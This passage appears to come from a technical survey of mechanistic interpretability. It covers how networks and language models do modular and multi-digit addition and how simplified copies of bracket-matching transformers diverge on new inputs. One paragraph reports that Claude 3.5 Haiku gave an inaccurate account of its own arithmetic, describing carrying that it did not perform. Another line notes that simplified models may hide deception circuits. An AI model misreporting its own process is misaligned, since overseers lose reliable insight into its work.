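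| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the second circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1. Nanda's network uses five circles, and the 113 numbers wrap around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, respectively.

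The evidence for this description is unusually complete. A formula using only the five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, over every pair of inputs and every possible answer. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single circle. Removing any one of the five waves from the output raises the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowers the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the description leaves out were slightly harming the network's performance.

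The description also explained the late jump in accuracy, although Nanda and colleagues hadn't used the jump to derive it. They measured how well the network did with only the five waves at points during training. This began to improve after about 1,400 passes. Accuracy on new pairs jumped much later, while training was removing the answers that the network had memorised.

The network has no token for 113 or any larger number, so the 12,769 pairs are the only inputs it can take. Few other descriptions of trained networks have been tested on every possible input.

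### The pizza method

Very similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. Another network, whose attention weights were constant instead of depending on the input, also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two inputs.

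On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints for all sums with the same answer lie on one line through the centre:

| Sum | Answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | none | 0 |

Doubling 15 degrees gives 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Doubling 195 degrees gives 390, which is also 30 degrees after subtracting a full turn. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

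The clock method has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do when its weights depend on the input. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. But unlike the clock, it has a weakness when two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, like 7 and 1, because their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to every slice.

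This weakness makes it possible to tell the methods apart. The right answer's score should shrink as the inputs approach opposite sides if the pizza description is correct, but should not depend on the distance between them if the clock description is. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in that score is unrelated to the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

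When they also cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. With one circle, the network was right on only 32.8% of pairs and failed completely at certain distances between the two inputs, as the pizza description predicts. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, because inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

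The clock description doesn't fully fit the ordinary network. When that network was cut down to one circle, its scores varied with the sum of the inputs, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues guess that this happens because the final scoring step is imprecise.

Other networks in the study used neither method, and some used several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Small changes in width or attention strength could switch a network from one method to the other. As with the many gate diagrams for XOR, correct answers can't show which method a network uses. Finding numbers arranged in a circle doesn't show this either, because both methods start from that arrangement.

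A researcher can also miss a method by looking for the wrong kind of wave. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that the networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies appear if the numbers are first put in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third) gives the fifth power, because 2 + 3 = 5. The fifth power is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication becomes addition of positions in the list, which the network can do on a circle.

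### Rules in single neurons

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do it. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, and the study used only operands and answers in that range. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =".

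Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts that matter by replacing one component's activation at a time with its activation on a different sum. They found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, measured by the score of the right answer on sums that the full model gets right. They then tested single neurons in the same way and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

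Next, they plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of operands, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron is active in subtractions when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when an operand or the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

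No single rule of this kind determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose four rules each add 1 to the score of every number that fits them:

| Rule for 226 − 68 | 148 | 158 | 160 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

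The right answer, 158, wins by one point. Without the last rule, it would tie with every even number from 150 to 164.

In these experiments too, accuracy depended only partly on the neurons for any one type of rule. When Nikankin and colleagues set all of those neurons to zero, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

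An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The researchers couldn't identify patterns in the remaining 9%, or nearly 300 neurons for each of the four operators. The test for a match was also fairly lenient, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between its strongest inputs and the rule's inputs was above 0.6. So a neuron labelled "first operand is even" may not activate for some even numbers, such as 226.

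The rules explain how the model gets sums right much better than they predict which sums it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama3-8B to fail on sums that too few rules covered. But in a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower when the model was wrong.

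### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reached a very different conclusion from two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and from Llama3.1-8B. It tested them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they store a number as a position on a line, which gives its rough size, and as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 96 are at the same point because both end in 6.

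To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted a reconstruction of the activation for the right one. The table shows how much each reconstruction raised the right answer's score. The general-purpose fit (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, using as many directions as the helix has components.

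| Task | Actual activation | Helix | General-purpose fit | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix recovers most of the effect for addition and subtraction, and beats the general-purpose fit. It does worse for multiplication and division, so the models probably store other information about numbers that these tasks need. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, which makes it unlikely that the shape is flexible enough to fit everything.

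In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method.

The evidence is much stronger for the helix than for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication step, which distinguishes the clock from the pizza method. They acknowledge this and add that the clock might be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

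### Rough size and last digit

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced its feed-forward neurons with 30 million features, which a separate network had learned, and traced which features influenced one another. For the sum 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

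```
about 36, about 60    -->  sum is about 92  --+

+-->  95
ends in 6, ends in 9  -->  sum ends in 5    --+
```

Neither path needs a carry. The rough estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct, but if the rough path gave 89 instead, the nearest would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10.

The last-digit path contains something like gates. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active only when both conditions hold, so it is roughly an AND. Ten combinations of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and a feature for "sum ends in 5" is roughly an OR over them. The AND features are necessary because an ordinary ReLU neuron can't detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two operands, for much the same reason that a single threshold unit can't compute XOR. Suppose a neuron adds one contribution from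 each operand and fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of those, though neither sum ends in 5.

The last-digit feature is also active outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where the model was predicting when a measurement would end, and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the model predicts that year, the feature for 6 and 9 is active. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

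Claude's explanation of its method was wrong. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

The diagram above simplifies an already simplified picture of the model. The substitute features reproduce the model imperfectly, and the researchers grouped them by hand. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

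### Whether the three accounts conflict

The accounts cover similar ranges:

| Account | Models | Numbers tested | Beyond that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in single neurons | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 1,000 in Llama3-8B, including the answer | The study left out longer numbers |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Operands from 0 to 99 | GPT-J stores numbers from 100 upwards differently |
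| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Operands from 0 to 99 | The last-digit feature also works in dates and tables |

They mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. The helix describes how a layer stores numbers, the rules describe when single neurons fire, and the two paths describe groups of features. A made-up neuron shows how one component can fit all three. Let s be a sum stored on the circle with period 10, and let the neuron be

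ReLU(cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9)

The neuron outputs 0.1 when the sum s ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Nikankin and colleagues could label it "result has remainder 5 when divided by 10", Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading the period-10 circle, and Lindsey and colleagues could place it in the last-digit path. If the cut-off is lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, the neuron also responds weakly to sums ending in 4 or 6, so the wave describes it more accurately than the rule does. A neuron that reads the line or the period-100 circle can similarly act as a rule about a range.

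The two studies do disagree on one point. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism and conclude that the models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see the clock as evidence that models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms. In practice, an algorithm and a bag of rules would differ in how they handle new numbers, but neither study tested numbers longer than the ones its account was built on. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studied comparisons instead of sums, found that rules described the models better than the alternatives it tried, but allows that exact computation may exist alongside rules in the same model.

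The method may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition. When an answer took several tokens, each token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circles. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and which one a model learned varied with the training procedure.

### Adding months in base ten

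The most detailed attempt to connect the accounts is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though language models store the months on a circle with twelve positions, where moving six steps from August would also give February.

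The best evidence is a set of interchange interventions between tasks. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the answer, separately for month questions and plain addition. Copying the activations along these directions from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers month questions correctly. Copying in the other direction produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. They had not fitted the directions to work across tasks, so this is a harder test than swapping within one task.

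The adding happens largely in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. Each neuron fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language companion to the paper, works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 5, the model adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and on the circle with period 10, it adds 6 and 8 to get 4 again. The circles with longer periods separate 14 from the other numbers that fit both results.

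This makes the "different levels" reading much more convincing, at least for Llama. Each of the 28 neurons follows a rule about remainders, as Nikankin and colleagues described, and together they compute positions on circles, as in the helix account. The work also comes closer to isolating the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't. A Llama neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used a separate sum for each operand. In plain addition, every neuron read a mixture of both operands, so the multiplication is less clear there.

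*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, and argues that Llama should handle unseen sums as long as the circuit controls the answer. Often it doesn't. Llama was right on 82% of month questions that added no more than a year, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Swapping activations from the wrongly answered month questions into a plain sum showed that Llama had still computed the right total in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could reach 30 and then choose the wrong month. The error in such cases comes from a later step that turns the total into a month, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how that step works.

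The plain sums also used only numbers from 1 to 100. The drop to 86% came mostly from sums where both numbers were large, which suggests that some neurons with longer periods are missing from the 28. Feucht and colleagues could change answers by moving the activations round the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. They don't assume that other models have the same mechanism.

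### Carrying in longer sums

When the numbers are longer, the answer no longer fits in one token, and carrying becomes hard to avoid. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. Of these accounts, this is the closest to the column method taught in schools.

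In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carrying in the model Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits for the columns that produce it. The textbook circuit avoids this problem by starting from the right.

Their explanation is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds, tens and units columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The tens and units together contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 hundreds. The whole part, 1, is the carry, and 5 + 1 gives the correct first digit of 651. An error of 0.1 in either direction would not change that digit. But if the true amount were 1.98, overestimating it by 0.03 would give 2.01 and make the digit one too high.

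This predicts that most errors are off by one and cluster where the carry amount is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues observed both. In the model's last layer, activations for the same column total lie along a continuous path from one digit's region to the next, ordered by carry amount, and most errors lie near the borders between regions. Simple classifiers could often read the right digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, and a correction method based on these readings recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy.

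The pattern of errors is better evidence for the noisy carry than the classifiers are, because the model doesn't always use the information that a classifier can read from a layer. The analysis also concentrates on the last layer, which is too late to show how the model forms its estimate. Still, the analysis shows when a gate description would be safe. A carry of 0, 1 or 2 describes Qwen3-4B well when the amount is near the middle of its range, such as 1.5, and fails most often when the columns to the right add up to almost exactly the next carry.

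## Bracket matching: simplified models on new inputs

Researchers often find shapes like the circles in adding networks by plotting a model's activations along only a few directions. These plots represent the model accurately only if the discarded directions don't matter much. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by making simplified copies of small transformers, checking that the copies behaved like the originals on familiar inputs, and then comparing the two on new inputs.

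### Balanced brackets and a readable algorithm

In a balanced string, every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. So `( [ ] { } )` is balanced, and `( [ ) ]` is not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `}` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

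A Dyck language is a set of strings with balanced brackets. Friedman and colleagues mainly used one with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to predict the next bracket in 200,000 of its strings. They evaluated the networks only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners, and took the closing bracket with the highest score as the network's prediction.

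People can write a transformer for this task by hand. The first layer computes the depth by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the last unmatched one. After `( [ ] { }`, for example, the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

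The trained networks resemble this algorithm. The first head attends broadly across the string and treats opening and closing brackets as opposites. The second attends most to the last unmatched bracket. In a plot of the second head's queries and keys, the direction of each point shows depth. But the first head also passes on each bracket's type and position, which the algorithm doesn't need for computing depth. Friedman and colleagues thought the network might also be using another algorithm.

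### Three simplified copies

Each copy changes only the second head, which matches queries against keys to decide where to attend:

- **Fewer dimensions:** keep only the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, for example 4 out of 32.
- **Clustering:** sort the queries and keys into groups, and replace each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One position:** give all the attention to the position with the best match, instead of spreading it over several.

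The first two depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

They compared the copies with the original on these test sets:

| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The types of bracket, but not the order of opening and closing | Perfect |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing | Almost perfect |
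| Greater depth | Nesting deeper than in training, up to 20 | About 75% |

Friedman and colleagues also counted how often a copy and the original made the same prediction, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each model predicts 75% of brackets correctly but they make their mistakes on different brackets, they disagree on half of the brackets.

The copy with only four dimensions made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures. It diverged considerably on unseen structures, where the original was still almost perfect. Clustering had the same problem. The one-position copy matched the original on both seen and unseen structures, but not at greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. So a copy that matches the original on one kind of new input may not match it on another.

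Almost any new string from the training distribution has an unseen structure. Ten brackets can open and close in 42 different orders, but 30 brackets can do so in about 9.7 million, far more than 200,000 training strings could cover. When the researchers tested a sample of new strings from this distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for the longer unseen structures. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have revealed the four-dimension copy's errors. The seen structures were unusual because none was longer than 30 brackets. However, the copies also did worse on unseen structures of at most 32 brackets, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Only the greater-depth set is clearly out of distribution for the network itself.

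### Why the errors run in both directions

The copies with fewer dimensions did worse than the original because they kept coarse information about depth and lost finer distinctions. One of the strongest signals in the queries and keys was whether the depth was odd or even. Suppose a made-up copy keeps only that signal and attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth is odd or even to match:

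| String so far | Current depth | Correct closing bracket | Copy's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `( [ ]` | 1 | `)` | `)` |
| `( [ ] {` | 2 | `}` | `}` |
| `( [ { } ]` | 1 | `)` | `}` |

This copy is correct on every string nested at most two deep. It fails in the last row because `(` and `{` are both at odd depths. The real copies made similar mistakes on short unseen structures, where they tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one.

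A copy with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The original seems to use extra directions to separate deep brackets, and fitting a copy only to shallower strings does nothing to preserve them. Fitting the copies to deeper strings might help, but a researcher would have to know in advance which new inputs to include.

Even that may not be enough, because a direction can matter a great deal without varying much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report one easy and one hard property of its input, and got both right on new examples. In its last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would preserve the easy property and could lose the hard one. The gap narrowed when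 the network learned the hard property first, so variance partly reflects the order of learning.

The one-position copy made the opposite error because it removed a weakness of the original. Suppose the original gives 0.4 of its attention to the correct `(` and 0.3 to each of two `[` brackets. The evidence for `]` adds up to 0.6, so the original wrongly predicts `]`. The copy gives all its attention to `(` and correctly predicts `)`. In the experiment, the copy's advantage was largest at high nesting depths and where the original already gave most attention to the right bracket.

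The description "attends to the last unmatched bracket" has the same flaw as the one-position copy. It predicts success at any depth, but the original network got about a quarter of the brackets wrong. A better description would add that the attention becomes less concentrated at depths greater than those seen in training.

### Code completion in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same on characters the original model had predicted correctly.

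The simplified models matched the original more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. This difference was statistically significant however many dimensions the simplified models kept. But they showed no clear difference in how often they matched the original on ordinary Java and on Java with deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that in real code, other clues often indicate which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on exact matching.

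The change of language mattered most for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function, and less for spaces and Java keywords such as "return". For repeated names, simplifying one attention head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

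To copy a name, the head must pick out one position among hundreds, so a small error in matching can produce the wrong letter. The model can often predict spaces and keywords from the text just before them, and several heads can supply that information. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it separately.

New inputs don't always make a simplified copy less faithful to the original. In another experiment, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplified copies matched the originals as well as on familiar inputs when a verb appeared in new combinations, and slightly less well when the sequences were longer than in training.

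All these models are small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. In a large model, other components might make up for a simplified head, or errors might accumulate when researchers simplify a whole circuit. This study can't show which is more likely. This matters more now that researchers replace much larger parts of a model, as Lindsey's team did with the feed-forward neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified version of a model would not show that the original has none.

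### Later work on brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested the readable algorithm more directly in the same kind of two-layer network. When they blocked the second head's attention to the last unmatched bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by only 1.4 points.

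The researchers also removed the directions that encode depth from the second layer's activations. This had almost no effect, so they concluded that the network doesn't need them there. But by that stage the head may already have used the depth to find its target. When they removed directions carrying information about nesting from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 points, which supports the idea that the head uses this information to select its target.

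Not every network solves the task this way. One of Sharma's networks did the matching in its first layer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that two-layer transformers typically reached at least 97% accuracy without attending neatly to the last unmatched bracket. They proved that even uniform attention can work, as long as the two brackets in each completed pair cancel out. Completed pairs can cancel because inserting `( )` into a string doesn't change which bracket has to close next.

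The mechanism is less tidy in larger models. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on finishing lines of code that needed between one and four closing brackets. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 attention heads favoured the right number of brackets at least 70% of the time in at least one of the four cases, but 27 did so in only one. A single head was almost always right in all four cases and outperformed the full model, which averaged 96%. A description based on that head alone would overestimate the model's accuracy, as the one-position copy did.

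In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a bracket circuit of 26 components in Pythia-1B. Removing the directions that store the open brackets lowered accuracy on held-out strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions made little difference. These strings contained only brackets, and they did not identify the circuit in natural text. They also measured how strongly the model's predictions constrain each component's weights. The ranking of components by this measure had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removal on the bracket strings, but only 0.16 in natural text containing brackets.

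### Predicting behaviour on shifted inputs

Knowing how a network works on familiar inputs can still help predict what it will do on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of one bracket type were balanced. Every unbalanced string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by comparing the totals. The string `) (` distinguishes this rule from true bracket matching, because its totals are equal but it isn't balanced.

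Some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, marked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually rejected strings like `) (`, so the heads were a good sign that a network had learned the nesting rule. But the heads didn't always cause the network to follow the rule. When the researchers forced all heads to attend evenly, networks with one kind of these heads got worse at applying the rule, and networks with another kind got better.

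The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with interchange interventions, which are closely related to ablation. They wanted to predict which of Llama-3-8B's answers would be right. For each new prompt in the task with two names, they took the part of the activations that carries the order of the names and swapped it into the activations for familiar prompts. If the swaps had the expected effect, they predicted the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

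When the language of the names changed, this method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests on shifted inputs. Its advantage was smaller where researchers understood less of the mechanism. For example, when exam questions included distracting text, the figures were 81% and 77%. The method works well partly because it checks the mechanism again on every new prompt, whereas an ablation result from familiar inputs may no longer apply.

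Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests like these should be standard. They say an explanation checked only on the distribution it was derived from can give an "illusion of understanding", and they call out-of-domain inputs a "natural stress test". They want researchers to choose inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it, and to predict when the model will succeed or fail. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly asks researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions generalise.

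The bracket networks support this argument, but they also show how much the result depends on the choice of test. The one-position copy would have passed a test on unseen structures, and the difference appeared only on deeper strings. Unless researchers can certify that a description holds over a whole region of inputs, they have to choose which new inputs to try. An explanation also needs to predict the network's mistakes. The network makes mistakes at depth 15, so an explanation that predicted perfect bracket matching there would be wrong about the network, even though it described the task correctly.

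## A bracket-counting circuit in a weight-sparse language model

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In one model, they found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so their description of the circuit correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists.

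### Training with few connections

In an ordinary ("dense") network, each neuron has connections to thousands of others, which makes superposition easy. To make it harder, Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

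They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits have much smaller parts than the indirect-object circuit, which is made of 26 attention heads. A node is a single neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the running list. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

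The search, called pruning, learns which nodes to keep by balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes. It fixes every deleted node at its average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task. A model with fewer nonzero weights has simpler circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits simpler and the predictions better.

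### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening double mark and another to an opening single mark.
2. That layer writes two numbers to the running list. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
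3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between. It copies the quote type from there.
4. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

With made-up values, the two numbers look like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 1 | 1 |
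| Opening single mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The quote detector is an OR gate on these inputs. The quote type has three values, so no two-valued gate describes it.

The description treats the head's query as a constant. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value over all the training data, not just the task. This raised the model's loss by only about 18% as much as setting the query to zero did, so the simplification is good but not exact. They also found that, elsewhere in the training data, the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They picked this node because it was so clear, and they say not all nodes are as clear.

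### Averaging open brackets

The second task is to close a list of numbers. A flat list needs `]` and a nested one needs `]]`, which the model treats as one token:

```
values = [5, 3, 11      -->  ]
values = [[5, 3, 11     -->  ]]
```

Gao and colleagues' circuit for this has 7 nodes and 4 edges, and works in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Every `[` switches on an "open bracket detector", which is one number inside an early attention head.
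2. **Average.** The head's query is almost zero, so the head attends equally to every token so far. Its output is the average of the detector over the whole context.
3. **Threshold.** A later head uses this average as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. Unless the query is large enough, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the query is large enough, the head signals `]]`.

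Suppose the detector is 1 at each `[` and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. These numbers are made up, but they follow the same steps:

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

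The average measures how common open brackets are in the context. Gao and colleagues call it "nesting depth", which fits the first two rows but not the last two. The nested list in the third row still has two open brackets but has twice as many tokens, so its average is the same as that of the short flat list.

Both failures occurred in the full, unpruned model. Gao and colleagues tested it on nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the number representing the average shrank, and the probability of the right answer fell with it until `]` became more likely. When they put a comment containing an unmatched `[` before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`.

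The description can be tested further. The circuit as drawn subtracts nothing for closing brackets, unlike the readable algorithm for balanced brackets. A finished list earlier in the code should also push the model towards `]]`, even though the list's brackets all match. If it doesn't, the diagram is missing something that handles closing brackets.

### Do dense models count the same way?

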